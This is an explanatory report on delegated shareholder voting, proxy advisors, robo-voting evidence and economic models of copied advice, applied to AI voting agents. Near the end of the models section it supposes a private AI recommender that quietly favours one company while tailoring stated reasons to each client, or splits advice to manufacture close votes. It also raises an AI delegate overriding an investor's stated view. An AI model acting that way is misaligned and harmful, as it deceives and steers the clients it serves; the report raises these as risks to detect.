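# What the record of proxy advisors and robo-voting predicts for AI voting agents

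## How shareholder votes are delegated and what an AI voting agent is

Shareholders of a public company elect its directors and approve or reject its largest transactions, normally at one meeting a year. Few attend, and most vote by proxy, which means someone else casts the vote on their behalf. For shares held in an investment fund, the fund's manager usually decides the vote. Many managers get help from a proxy advisor, a firm that sells research and recommendations on company ballots. Two advisors, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have most of that business. AI systems have started to do some of the same work. An AI voting agent is one that recommends or casts governance votes for someone else. Such agents are new, so most evidence on delegated voting comes from fund managers and proxy advisors.

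### Who holds the vote and how it reaches the count

A person who invests in an index fund owns part of the fund. The fund owns the company shares, so it holds the votes, and its board can delegate them to the investment adviser that runs the portfolio. In December 2026 the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), restated the adviser's duties in its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*. An adviser with voting authority must understand the client's objectives, investigate enough to avoid voting on materially wrong information, vote in the client's best interest and disclose its own conflicts. The client is the fund, so the adviser votes for it as a single client even if its investors disagree about matters such as executive pay.

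The guidance confirms that an adviser can agree with an index fund to abstain on every vote or to vote only on certain matters. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the guidance also accepts two ways of leaving the decision to others. In mirror voting, the adviser casts the fund's shares in the same proportions as the votes of the company's other shareholders. In pass-through voting, the fund's investors state how their portion of the shares should be voted, usually by picking a policy from a menu.

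Suppose a company asks for an advisory vote on its executives' pay, known as say-on-pay, and an index fund holds some of the shares. The SEC's *Concept Release on the U.S. Proxy System* (2010) describes the voting process. The company sets a record date, and whoever holds shares on that date may vote. For most of the shares, the company's register lists only Cede & Co., the nominee of the Depository Trust Company (DTC), where banks and brokers keep their customers' shares in a common pool. DTC tells the company how many shares each bank and broker held on the record date, and signs an "omnibus proxy" that passes its voting right to them. The company asks each bank and broker how many of its customers own the shares, and supplies its proxy statement, which describes the pay plan and the other items up for a vote. The banks and brokers have five business days to forward it to those customers.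 Most hire a contractor to do this; in 2010 one firm, Broadridge, said it handled over 98% of US vote processing.

The fund, as a customer of one of those banks, gets a voting instruction form. Meanwhile, the advisor has studied the same proxy statement and written a report recommending a vote for or against the pay plan. The recommendation appears beside the fund's ballot on an electronic voting platform. Someone at the manager may approve or change it, or nobody may review it. In either case, the platform sends the instruction to the bank's contractor, which adds up the instructions from all the bank's customers and submits a proxy card to the tabulator, often the agent that keeps the company's share register. The tabulator checks the total against DTC's list and counts the votes.

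As of 2010, nobody along this chain could tie a particular vote to a particular share. A broker that had lent out some of its customers' shares might receive instructions for more votes than it held, and then had to decide whose votes to cut. Under this system, it is hard for an investor, or software acting for one, to confirm that an instruction counted.

### Why owners and managers buy advice

If someone owns $10,000 of a company's shares and the better result on a ballot item would raise the company's value by 1%, they stand to gain $100, but only if their vote changes the result. If the chance of that is one in 10,000, which is a high estimate for a large company, studying the ballot has an expected gain of one cent. Economists call this rational apathy. Each owner does well to stay uninformed, even though owners as a group would gain from informed votes. *Shareholder Democracy with AI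 Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) starts from this problem, and turnout is consistent with it. According to figures cited by the SEC (2019), institutions voted 91% of their shares in 2018, while individual investors voted 28% of theirs.

The 91% figure does not show that fund managers research their votes. A manager that researches a ballot pays the whole cost, while the gain goes to every shareholder, including the customers of rival funds. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?*, professors John Matsusaka and Chong Shu write that mutual funds, especially index funds, have weak incentives to inform themselves. The number of items on the ballots makes research harder still. Vanguard, one of the largest index managers, voted on nearly 169,000 items in 2018. The average mutual fund voted on 1,504 proposals at US-listed companies in 2017, according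 to an industry count quoted by the SEC. But an ordinary fund also has far fewer people than Vanguard.

According to BlackRock's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026), its team for index funds voted on 154,110 proposals at 16,674 meetings of 12,296 companies in the year to June 2026. The team has just over 60 people, and BlackRock calls it one of the largest in the industry. BlackRock counted 98,629 of those proposals in April, May and June, which comes to about 25 per person per working day if nobody did anything else. Much of this work is routine. Roughly half of the year's items were director elections and other board matters, and less than 1% were shareholder proposals, the resolutions that shareholders themselves put on the ballot. BlackRock says it follows no advisor's recommendations, but few managers could staff a team of that size, and an advisor can spread the cost of reading one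 proxy statement over thousands of clients.

Those economics favour a small number of large advisors. *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026) puts the combined US market share of ISS and Glass Lewis at more than 90%, with over 3,000 clients for ISS and about 1,300 for Glass Lewis. *Shareholder Engagement* (Tsu and Wang) traces a higher figure, 97%, to a statement at an April 2025 hearing of the US House of Representatives titled "Exposing the Proxy Advisory Cartel", so it deserves less weight than a measurement would. Citing concerns about concentration, the US Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter in which it had promised not to act against ISS, according to Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*. Market share does not measure influence, however, because a client can buy a report and ignore it.

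### Degrees of delegation

How much a client hands over varies a great deal. The SEC describes the services that advisors sell, and they form a rough ladder.

| What the client buys | Who writes the voting rules | Who settles each item | Who submits the ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | Client | Client | Client |
| Recommendation under the benchmark policy | Advisor | Client, with advice | Client |
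| Recommendation under a custom policy | Client | Client, with advice | Client |
| Ballot filled in advance | Either | Advisor, unless the client steps in | Client, after any review |
| Automatic submission | Either | Advisor | Advisor |

A benchmark policy is the advisor's standard set of voting rules, which it applies to clients who choose no others. Its effect is clearest where reasonable people differ. In 2024 AtriCure, a US company, asked shareholders to shield its officers from some lawsuits, as Delaware law had recently begun to allow. Glass Lewis recommended voting against the proposal, and ISS recommended voting for it. As Lux and colleagues point out, Glass Lewis gave its clients a single house recommendation, though some of them almost certainly leaned the other way. Glass Lewis plans to drop its house recommendations from 2027. Tsu and Wang expect it to offer a choice of perspectives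 instead, such as one friendlier to management and one centred on sustainability.

A custom policy is a set of rules written for one investor, which the advisor applies. At an SEC meeting in 2018, the head of ISS said that 87% of the shares it votes for clients follow the clients' own policies, and the head of Glass Lewis put customised voting at 80% or more. Both had reason to play down their firms' power. The ISS figure also counts shares, so a few very large clients can make it high, and neither figure measures how far the typical custom policy departs from the benchmark.

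The last two rows of the table cover whether a person looks at the ballot before it goes out, which can vary separately from what the first three rows cover. For example, a pension fund might write its own detailed rules and let the platform submit every ballot unseen, while a small manager might use the benchmark policy and still read each contested item. Robo-voting usually means casting votes exactly as the advisor recommends without reviewing them. Over several decades, advisors moved from selling research to handling the whole voting process. *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly 2026), a speech by the head of the SEC's investment management division, attributes this change partly to rules that led managers to vote every proxy.

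### Four designs of AI voting agent

The simplest design summarises the proxy statement, picking out the facts that bear on each item and leaving the decision to a person. Broadridge is building a tool of this kind to extract and organise proxy data, with a reported accuracy of 95% before any human review. The tool barely fits the term "voting agent", since it neither advises nor votes, but this report includes it because a voter who reads only the summary depends on the facts the system selected. At 95% accuracy, one extracted fact in twenty would be wrong before review. The closest counterpart is research without recommendations, which ISS has begun to sell separately.

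A second design applies a written policy. The investor states rules, for instance to oppose a pay plan when pay has risen while the share price has fallen over three years, and the system checks each ballot against them. This is very close to the custom policy, of which ISS ran about 480 in 2025, but it costs less. A manager can run such a system itself, and JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have already announced moves from advisors to their own AI-driven platforms. A policy for every client, or for every investor in a fund, also becomes affordable. The hard part is still deciding what words like "excessive" cover, whether an analyst or a model applies the policy.

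An AI delegate casts votes meant to match one person's or group's preferences, and so has to predict what they would choose. Fulay and colleagues set this out formally. For investor $i$ and proposal $k$, a language model takes what it knows of the investor's preferences, $x_i$, and the proposal, $p_k$, and returns a probability $\pi_i(x_i, p_k)$ that the investor would support it. The fund weights each probability by the investor's share of its money, $v_i$, and adds them up:

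$$\sum_i v_i\,\pi_i(x_i, p_k)$$

The fund can then split its votes in that proportion or cast them all with the majority. The outcome can depend on whether the fund first rounds each investor's predicted support to a yes or no. For example, three investors might own 45%, 35% and 20% of a fund, and the model might put their chances of supporting a proposal at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. The weighted sum is 0.625, so a fund that goes with the majority votes in favour. If the fund rounds first, support falls to 45% and it votes against. Fulay and colleagues leave both options open.

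They also leave open which preference the delegate should serve. It could predict how the investor would vote today, or how the investor would vote with far more time and knowledge. A tester can compare the first prediction with a vote the person actually casts, but usually has nothing to compare the second with. A system that votes against someone's stated view because it predicts they would change their mind if better informed would also be hard to hold to account. The nearest existing practice is pass-through voting, though it is only loosely similar. Fulay and colleagues imagine an investor who backs climate proposals except in the industry where they work. A delegate could in principle learn that policy, but the short menus used in pass-through voting don't include it.

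The fourth design receives a goal, such as raising the value of the shares, and works out which vote serves it. Its closest counterpart is a manager's in-house voting team. BlackRock says that its house policy aims solely at clients' long-term financial interests, and its staff consider each company's circumstances when they apply that policy. But they work from published guidelines, not directly from the goal. An agent that receives only the goal and devises its own rules has no established counterpart. The goal is also less definite than it sounds, because nobody knows in advance how a vote will affect the share price, the effect may differ between next month and ten years from now, and an index investor who also owns the company's competitors may not want what is best for that company alone.

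Each of these except the summariser can run with or without a person casting the final vote. An AI recommender advises a person, who then votes. If the same model submitted votes automatically, it would be the machine version of the arrangement in the bottom row of the table.

### Four questions for the evidence

Investors who follow the same advice often vote alike, but so do investors who each read the ballot and reach the same sensible conclusion. Only copying is a concern, because it spreads one advisor's mistake to everyone who follows the advice. To show that delegates herd, a study therefore has to distinguish copying from independent agreement. With AI agents, the common source could be a model shared by many voting systems that appear independent.

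The proxy advisor ISS has a potential conflict of interest because it sells consulting to some of the companies on whose ballots it makes recommendations. The maker of an AI voting agent could also have customers on both sides of a vote, or its own views on the issues being decided.

A default is the vote that goes in when the investor does nothing. Most investors do nothing, because of rational apathy. Defaults have changed before. Brokers could vote their silent customers' shares in uncontested director elections until the New York Stock Exchange ended the practice shortly before 2010. For a fund investor today, the default is usually the manager's house policy. An AI delegate would replace that policy with a guess about what the individual wants, which would fit the investor better only if the guess were closer to their wishes than the house policy is.

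Pass-through programmes give investors a say in how their fund votes, and using it takes a few minutes. The case for AI delegates rests on the idea that people have preferences about these votes and lack only the time to express them. The record of these programmes bears directly on that idea, because it shows whether investors take up the offer, whether those who do resemble those who don't, and whether the fund's votes change as a result.

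## Economic models of voters who buy or copy advice

The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for putting a question of fact to a vote in 1785. Suppose 101 people vote on whether a merger would raise a company's value. Each is right 60% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. The majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are, and the binomial formula gives the chance of that:

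$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{101-k}\approx 0.98$$

On average, about 61 voters are right, and the number rarely falls below 51. Condorcet's jury theorem generalizes this result. As such a group grows, the accuracy of its majority approaches 100%. If each voter were right less than half the time, the majority of a larger group would be wrong more often.

*Aggregating Information by Voting* describes Condorcet's electorate as people who want the same outcome and disagree only about which of two policies would achieve it. The theorem also assumes that each person has one vote and that voters make mistakes independently. Shareholders meet these conditions roughly at best, since some hold far more shares than others and some have social as well as financial goals. Voting advice mainly threatens the independence of their mistakes.

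### What copying does to a majority

Now let $m$ of the 101 voters copy a single source that is right 70% of the time, and let $X$ be the number of correct votes among those who still decide for themselves. When the source is right, the copiers supply $m$ correct votes and the others need only $51-m$ more. When it is wrong, the others have to supply all 51. If the source's mistakes are also independent of everyone else's, the majority's accuracy is

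$$0.7\,P(X\ge 51-m)+0.3\,P(X\ge 51)$$

| Copiers | Independent voters | Majority right when the source is right | Majority right when the source is wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | n/a | n/a | 98% |
| 2 | 99 | 99% | 96% | 98% |
| 20 | 81 | over 99.9% | 34% | 80% |
| 41 | 60 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% | 70% |

With 20 copiers, the group's chance of being right is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.34, or about 0.80. With 41, the remaining 60 voters almost never produce 51 correct votes by themselves, so the group is only as accurate as the source. Copying raises each copier's accuracy from 60% to 70% but makes the group much less accurate. The source would have to be right about 97% of the time for 20 copiers not to lower the group's accuracy.

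Copying does damage because the copied votes all land on the same side. If those 20 people tossed coins instead, their votes would largely cancel out, and the majority would be right about 95% of the time. If they stayed at home, it would be right about 97% of the time. Whether copying hurts depends on how much the other 81 voters know independently. If those 81 were tossing coins, the 20 copiers would raise the group's accuracy from 50% to about 69%.

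Mutual funds that almost always vote as their advisor recommends have voted only around 2% of shares in recent years, according to Matsusaka and Shu's account of robo-voting on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. That is close to the table's row with two copiers, where accuracy barely changes. But their count leaves out pension funds and funds that follow advice on most items and study the rest. The rows with 20 and 41 copiers would apply if those groups were large, or if many investors came to rely on one AI model.

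### When good advice makes the vote worse

The calculation takes the number of copiers as given, but in the model in *Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Malenko, 2019), shareholders choose whether to copy. They all want to increase the company's value, and a proposal is equally likely to raise or lower it. One advisor, with no conflict of interest, sets a fee for its recommendation. Each shareholder then buys the recommendation, pays for their own research, does both or does neither. Nobody abstains, and shareholders with no information vote at random.

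In this model a shareholder's information matters only if the other votes tie. Research that is right with probability $p$ beats a coin toss by $p-\tfrac12$, so as a share of what the shareholder has at stake it is worth

$$\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\times P(\text{the other votes tie})$$

In a 2016 working version, Malenko and Malenko give an example with 35 shareholders, whose own research is right 65% of the time and costs 1.5% of the stake. If nobody did research, the other 34 votes would tie 13.6% of the time, and research would be worth 0.15 × 13.6%, or about 2% of the stake. That exceeds the cost, so some shareholders do research. As more of them do, ties become rarer and research loses value, until each shareholder does research with a probability of 44.5%. By the model's formulas, the majority is then right about 79% of the time.

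The next case adds an advisor that is right 75% of the time. Nobody buys its advice if the fee is above 2.5% of the stake. Between 1.6% and 2.5%, some shareholders buy and others still do their own research. Below 1.6%, nobody does research, which Malenko and Malenko call complete crowding out. The advisor earns the most by charging just under 1.6%. At that fee, the formulas imply that about 21% of shareholders buy the advice, the rest vote at random, and the majority is right about 70% of the time. That is nine percentage points lower than without the advisor, even though the advisor is honest and better informed than any single shareholder.

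No shareholder has a reason to behave differently, because the 75% signal is better than the 65% signal and has about the same price. A shareholder who did independent research would offset some of the mistakes that the advisor's followers all repeat. But all 35 shareholders would share that gain, and the one who paid for the research would get only a thirty-fifth of it. Malenko and Malenko use this point against the argument that sophisticated investors would not buy advice that harmed them.

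The fee is a separate problem because it keeps good information from most voters. In this example, even an advisor that was never wrong would raise the majority's accuracy only to about 84%, because it would earn the most by selling to about one shareholder in six, and the rest would still vote at random.

Lowering the advisor's fee can make the vote worse or better. While some shareholders still do research, a small cut makes the vote worse because more of them stop. Once nobody does research, every further cut helps because the advice replaces random votes. When the fee is close to zero, everyone follows the advisor, so the majority is right as often as the advisor is. In the example that is 75% of the time, which is better than the 70% under the monopoly fee but worse than the 79% without any advisor. To improve the vote, a monopolist has to be right more than 92% of the time, and a free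 advisor more than 79%. The crowding-out result therefore weakens when advice is free. It reverses if the advice is more accurate than the whole group would have been without it, which is a higher standard than beating the average analyst.

AI could also make a shareholder's own research cheap. If all 35 shareholders did research independently and there was no advisor, the majority would be right more than 96% of the time. But 35 shareholders who put the same question to the same AI model share one signal, even if each thinks of the answer as their own research. Researchers would have to measure how much different AI models' mistakes overlap. Tailoring the advice to each client's goals wouldn't help, since the shareholders in this economic model all have the same goal.

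Disclosing more about an advisor's accuracy can also make votes less accurate. Suppose the advisor is equally likely to be useless or to be right 70% of the time. If shareholders can't tell which, they rely on it very little, and the vote is almost as good as without it. If they can tell, they ignore the useless advisor but give up their own research to follow the other one. By the model's formulas, the majority is then right about 73% of the time on average. Publishing an AI recommender's accuracy score could have the same effect if the recommender was accurate enough to attract followers but not accurate enough to replace their research.

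All of this assumes that voters would do some research without an advisor. In the example, nobody would have done any if it had cost more than about 2% of the stake. Their votes would then have been no better than coin tosses, so an honest advisor could only have helped. Many small fund managers are probably in that position. Advice should crowd out more research at companies whose owners can afford to investigate, and the limited evidence fits this. *The real effects of proxy advisors on the firm* found that advisors' influence lowered company value where there were large institutional shareholders, but the strength of the result varied with the statistical specification.

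### Why an advisor without a conflict might slant its advice

Investors want different things, so an advisor that sells one set of recommendations has to choose whose wishes to follow. *Shareholder Democracy and the Market for Voting Advice* (Câmara, Matsusaka and Shu, 2025) works out which choice is most profitable, building on an earlier theory by Matsusaka and Shu about investors with social goals. In the model, each proposal has a financial return $r$ and a social return $s$, such as lower carbon emissions. A fund gives the social return a weight $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and favours the proposal if $\theta s+(1-\theta)r$ is positive. The advisor applies the same test with a weight $\alpha$ that it chooses, and sells only the resulting yes or no.

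Funds in this model value a vote that fits their preferences even when it can't change the result. That is a reasonable description of most company ballots, because by Câmara and colleagues' count the margin was under five percentage points in only 2.7% of them. Some funds care more than others, by an amount $\lambda$. A socially responsible fund that advertises its voting record would have a high $\lambda$, and a small index fund a low one. If a monopolist can charge each fund what the advice is worth to it, the most profitable weight is

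$$\alpha^*=E[\theta]+\frac{\operatorname{cov}(\lambda,\theta)}{E[\lambda]}$$

This is the average of the weights that funds want, with each fund counted in proportion to how much it cares.

For example, 80 funds might want a social weight of 0.1 and have a $\lambda$ of 1, while 20 want a weight of 0.8 and have a $\lambda$ of 4. The advisor chooses a weight of 0.45. Suppose a proposal has a social return of 2 and a financial return of −1. It is worth 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7 to the 80 funds, so they would reject it if they knew the facts. At the advisor's weight it is worth 0.45 × 2 − 0.55 × 1 = 0.35, so the advisor recommends approval. All the funds follow the recommendation, because slanted advice still serves them better on average than voting without information. The proposal then passes against the interests of the 80 funds, even if nobody at the advisor has an ideology or a consulting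 client.

Adding a second advisor doesn't necessarily improve the advice. Two advisors with identical policies would compete the price down to zero, so they adopt different policies, and an investor whose preferences fall between the two may get worse advice than a monopolist would have sold. The model predicts that advisors disagree most where social and financial returns conflict. Câmara and colleagues report that ISS and Glass Lewis gave opposite recommendations on 46% of environmental and social shareholder proposals from 2008 to 2021, and on 16% of governance proposals. This supports the model only modestly, because the rate also varied widely within governance, from 0% on proposals about staggered board terms to 43% on proposals for an independent chair, which is higher than the 40% for climate change. The model treats governance proposals as mostly financial, so it explains little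 of that variation.

The slant depends on advisors offering few policies. Câmara and colleagues assume that each policy needs its own team of specialists, and AI could remove most of that cost. When every type of fund can buy a policy that uses exactly its own weight, the slant disappears, and the vote matches what a fully informed majority would choose. If only a few firms sell the tailored policies, they keep more of the gain, but the votes are the same.

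Partial tailoring is less safe, because a menu with one policy friendly to management and another centred on sustainability, like the one Glass Lewis is expected to offer, could serve investors in the middle worse than a single central policy. The reversal also requires investors to know what weight they want. In the model, advisors never misread a proposal, so their recommendations differ only because their weights do. Tailoring therefore removes the slant in this model but does not solve the copying problem in the jury calculation, since a hundred tailored policies that all rely on one AI model's mistaken reading of a pay plan would still share that mistake.

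Advice can also be biased when all investors share a goal, if the advisor earns more from close votes. Malenko, Malenko and Spatt (2021), in *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice*, distinguish the research report, which subscribers pay for, from the recommendation, which often reaches everyone through the press. In their model, the advisor knows whether a proposal is good and commits in advance to a rule for turning the report into a recommendation. If there were only one shareholder, the advisor would put all its information in the report and none in the recommendation. But when there are many shareholders, the recommendation changes the votes of those who never read the report, which affects how much the report is worth to subscribers.

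Suppose 90 of 100 board nominees are good. Without recommendations, almost everyone votes for all 100, no vote is close, and the advisor's report isn't worth buying. The advisor could instead recommend against the 10 bad nominees and 10 of the good ones. To a shareholder who sees the negative recommendation but not the report, the nominee is then equally likely to be good or bad. These shareholders split their votes, which makes the vote close and gives a shareholder who might decide it a reason to buy the report. The report itself stays accurate because subscribers pay for accuracy. The advisor therefore gains by recommending against the likely outcome too often, whether that outcome is approval or rejection.

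Recommendations for the expected winner should therefore pass almost unopposed, while recommendations against it should divide shareholders and be wrong more often. Consistent with this, Malenko and colleagues cite a statistical estimate by Blonien and colleagues (2024) that ISS made very few errors when it sided with management and more when it opposed management. But these error rates can't show that advisors seek controversy, because an advisor with no such motive would produce the same pattern. If 10 of 100 nominees were bad and the advisor misjudged a tenth of the bad ones and a tenth of the good ones, it would oppose 9 bad nominees and 9 good ones. Half of its negative recommendations would then be wrong, compared with about 1% of its positive ones.

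Even so, Malenko and colleagues conclude that banning recommendations could make votes worse, because even a slanted recommendation contains some information. Without it, small shareholders would vote on their existing beliefs about the proposal, which usually means siding with management.

An advisor has an incentive to stir up controversy only if some voters see its recommendation but not its analysis. These voters can be paying clients who lack the time to read the analysis, so keeping recommendations private wouldn't remove the incentive. Cheap AI might weaken it by reading the full report for every client and voting on the contents, and the incentive would disappear if nobody relied on the recommendation alone any longer. A vendor that gave away recommendations and charged for the analysis would bring the incentive back, with a larger audience for the free part. Tailored advice could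 even strengthen it, because a vendor that advises each client privately could produce a close vote by telling half of them to vote yes and half to vote no, although the published model doesn't cover that case.

### Why advice is uniform, and whether cheap tailoring would change it

Clients have long complained that advisors treat different companies and investors alike. In a 2016 survey by McCahery and colleagues, which Câmara and colleagues cite, 30% of investors found the advice too standardised. Câmara and colleagues' main model assumes uniform advice rather than explaining it, by limiting each advisor to one policy. A simple reason for such a limit would be the cost of staffing several policies. Malenko and colleagues suggest that uniform advice can also help an advisor create controversy. For example, ISS has had a guideline against directors who sit on more than five public company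 boards, which lets it oppose a good nominee without contradicting its own report. The report can describe the nominee's long experience and light duties elsewhere, so a careful reader may well support the nominee. Someone who sees only the "against" can't tell whether anything is wrong beyond the number of seats.

Levit and Tsoy (2022), in *A Theory of One-Size-Fits-All Recommendations*, explain uniform advice as a way for an expert to hide a conflict of interest. In their model, an expert publicly recommends to two parties whether each should adopt a policy. Only the expert knows what the policy is worth to each party and what its own conflict of interest is. Suppose it tells one company's shareholders to adopt a new pay plan and another's to reject it. The shareholders who heard "adopt" may suspect that the expert stands to gain from their decision. If it tells both to adopt, neither group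 can tell where the expert's interest lies. Levit and Tsoy show that hiding the conflict this way gives the expert more influence, and that the advice can be worth following even when the two parties' payoffs are unrelated. In a 2020 online appendix, they show that if the expert must disclose its bias, only one of the two parties follows its recommendations, and those recommendations are the best ones for that party.

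How advisors respond as AI makes individual policies affordable could distinguish these explanations. If they give uniform advice because tailoring is expensive, they should abandon standard policies. If they use uniform advice to hide a conflict of interest, they have a reason to keep standard policies even when tailoring costs nothing. The result of Levit and Tsoy's model would then still hold, as long as the advice stayed public.

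The model doesn't cover private advice. Its parties can compare what the expert told each of them, and that comparison makes a split recommendation look suspicious. A client with a private AI recommender sees only its own advice. The vendor could favour one company in every client's recommendations and vary the stated reasons to suit each client, without needing a uniform policy to disguise the favouritism. To detect this, clients would have to pool their recommendations, or an outsider would have to test the system with many invented clients.

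## Voting records: how many investors follow the advisors

The harm from copying depends on how many voters do it. Voting records are only indirect evidence of that number, because they show how often an investor's votes matched an advisor's recommendations, and votes can match without copying. Most of the research is about US mutual funds because they have had to publish their votes since 2003.

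### What a 95% match can mean

Most items on company ballots are uncontroversial. In 2017 ISS recommended voting for about 93% of management's proposals, according to *Funds and Proxy Voting*, a defence of fund managers by their US trade association, the Investment Company Institute (ICI). A fund that always voted with management, without consulting ISS, would have matched its recommendations on about 93% of those proposals.

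Suppose a fund votes on 1,000 such proposals, of which ISS opposes 70, and its votes match ISS's recommendations on 950. Three different processes could have produced the same published votes. The fund may have studied the 70 proposals that ISS opposed and sided with ISS on 20 of them. It may have copied ISS on everything except 50 proposals that its staff cared about. Or it may have written its own policy, which departs from the ISS benchmark on 50 proposals, and let ISS apply the policy and submit the ballots.

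The three funds differ in how they would have voted if ISS had recommended the opposite on the same facts. The fund that did its own research would have changed none of its votes, and the copying fund would have changed nearly all of them. The fund with a custom policy would have changed only the votes where ISS also applied that policy differently. ISS's influence is this change in votes, which nobody can observe directly. In a working paper submitted to the SEC, the finance researcher Chong Shu (2020) gives an extreme case of agreement without influence. In 2017 ISS supported the pay of Warren Buffett and Charles Munger at Berkshire Hathaway, who each earned a $100,000 salary, and 99.7% of the votes also supported it.

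### Counting the investors who match

Critics of the advisors often start from *The Realities of Robo-Voting* (2018), a report by the American Council for Capital Formation. Corporations fund the council, according to Matsusaka and Shu on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, and negative recommendations hurt corporate managers. The report found that 175 asset managers, with more than $5 trillion between them, matched ISS on over 95% of proposals. In a later letter to the US Labor Department, its author, Timothy Doyle (2020), counted 151 managers at a 96% threshold and 82, with over $1.3 trillion, at 99%. Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% therefore removed more than half of the managers and about three quarters of the assets, though Doyle calls the decreases minor. Since a fund that always backed management could match ISS around 93% of the time, a 95% threshold may include many funds that did not copy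 ISS.

Doyle accepts that shared views might explain some of the matching, and points instead to how quickly investors vote. In a survey of companies, also published by the council, 20% of shareholders' votes came in within three days of an adverse recommendation. But an investor whose custom policy runs automatically would vote as fast as one who copies the benchmark. Votes that come in later can also be automatic. *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2024) uses records from Glass Lewis's voting platform, where most funds had set any ballots they hadn't reviewed to be submitted automatically four days before the meeting.

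In *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?*, Iliev and Lowry (2015) found that over 25% of mutual funds relied almost entirely on ISS's recommendations, while others gave them little weight. Funds relied on ISS less when they had more to gain from doing their own research and could do it more cheaply, as the economic models predict.

Funds must report how they voted but need not name their advisor. Shu could tell which funds were ISS customers by matching their reports to the voting platforms that fill them in, since each platform has its own layout and wording. For the same shareholder proposal at Apple in 2019, BlackRock's form has "Disclose Board Diversity and Qualification", while JPMorgan's has a proposal "entitled True Diversity Board Policy". The share of ISS customers that robo-voted with ISS grew from 12% in 2006 to 23% in 2017, and fund groups that offered index funds were more likely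 to robo-vote this way.

Matsusaka and Shu used the same method on 65 million votes from 2008 to 2021. They counted a fund family, meaning all the funds under one manager, as a robo-voter if at least 99% of its votes followed one source. Roughly a third of families qualified in 2021, with about 22% following ISS, 4% Glass Lewis and 6% company management. With a cut-off of 99.9%, the total fell to 20%. Among ISS customers alone the rate was 35%, compared with 23% four years earlier. That gap probably comes from differences in samples and definitions, because Matsusaka and Shu found that robo-voting had been roughly stable since 2013.

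These families are mostly small. In 2021, not counting pension funds, those that followed ISS cast 1.1% of all votes, and those that followed Glass Lewis cast 0.2%. Robo-voters held more votes than the winning margin in fewer than 2% of elections.

Mutual funds' votes are also a poor guide to how other investors vote. Since July 2023 hedge funds, banks, private wealth managers and other large institutions have had to disclose their say-on-pay votes. *Optional Shareholder Voting* (Iliev and Lowry, 2026) analysed these disclosures for 7,021 annual meetings. In 2025 these institutions voted shares worth $22 trillion, against $9 trillion for mutual funds. Yet only 44% of the institutions voted at all, and a third had a stated policy of never voting. Small mutual funds tended to follow ISS, but small institutions of the other kinds mostly either didn't vote or backed management. Of the private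 wealth managers that voted on at least ten items, 63% sided with management practically every time. An investor that doesn't want to think about a ballot therefore doesn't necessarily follow an advisor, because its choice of shortcut depends on whether it has to vote and which service it already pays for.

### How many votes a recommendation moves

To measure influence, researchers look for cases in which the recommendation changes while the proposal stays much the same. *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Shen, 2016) found such cases in ISS's rules for say-on-pay votes in 2010 and 2011. ISS examined a company's pay plan closely only if its one-year and three-year shareholder returns fell below the median for its industry peers. Companies just below the median should closely resemble those just above it, except that ISS looked harder at their pay. Economists call this kind of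 comparison a regression discontinuity.

ISS opposed 10% of the pay plans just above the line and 25% of those just below it, as Malenko (2016) explains in a summary of the study. Shareholder support also dropped at the line, by an amount that implies a negative recommendation lowered a plan's support by 25 percentage points. If 15 in every 100 companies get a negative recommendation only because they fell below the line, and each loses 25 points, average support falls by 0.15 × 25, or 3.75 points. Companies' pay levels and other characteristics changed smoothly across the line. Support did not drop there in samples where ISS had not applied the rule, nor at other cut-offs that the researchers made up as a check.

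The estimate covers only say-on-pay votes in two years at companies near the cutoff. Malenko thinks it may hold more widely, because ordinary regressions give similar figures in this sample and stay stable for other companies and later years. That argument requires the bias in ordinary regressions to be small for those companies and years too, which the study couldn't test.

Copying may not account for the whole 25-point effect. ISS analyzed the companies below the line more closely, and some investors may have read its analysis and been persuaded. But the effect was stronger where institutional ownership was larger and more dispersed, and where more institutions held small positions or traded often. Such investors have the least reason to study a pay plan, so copying probably explains much of the effect.

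Shu's method also lets us compare ISS customers with other funds voting on the same proposal. In 2012, when ISS recommended against a director, its customers were 17 percentage points more likely than other funds to vote against. By 2017 the gap was 27 points, and the gap for say-on-pay votes grew similarly. Both groups vote on the same director, so the director's quality can't explain the gap. The funds' own opinions might, since a fund that dislikes long-serving directors may choose an advisor that does too.

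Funds that switched advisor provide a partial answer to this objection. After 32 fund families moved to ISS's platform, their agreement with ISS on contentious director elections rose by 22 points, and after 46 families left, their agreement fell by 20. A fund might switch because its views had changed, but both shifts are close in size to the gap between customers and non-customers. The growth of that gap is harder to interpret. Shu's *The proxy advisory industry*, the published version of the research, reports that advisors tend to revise recommendations that many investors have voted against. If ISS moved towards its customers' views between 2012 and 2017, the gap could have widened without any increase in copying.

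The published study also separates the effect of the advice from that of the voting software. Some funds subscribe to both advisors but vote through only one platform. Those on ISS's platform agreed with ISS 13 percentage points more often, and those on Glass Lewis's platform agreed with Glass Lewis 19 percentage points more often. These funds had both sets of advice, so a likely reason is that the platform had already filled in one set on the ballot. Funds choose their platform, so some of the difference may reflect an existing preference for that advisor. Still, the finding suggests that a tool's influence, including an AI recommender's, depends partly on whether its answer is submitted when the user does nothing.

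The essay *Better not to vote than to vote in ignorance* describes a study by Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch, who compared 2011 say-on-pay results across companies with different kinds of owners. They assumed that investors with more than 5% of a company do their own research, and attributed the response to ISS to the smaller institutions. On that assumption, a negative ISS recommendation moved between 10% and 34% of the smaller institutions' votes. This estimate would change if ISS also influenced some large holders.

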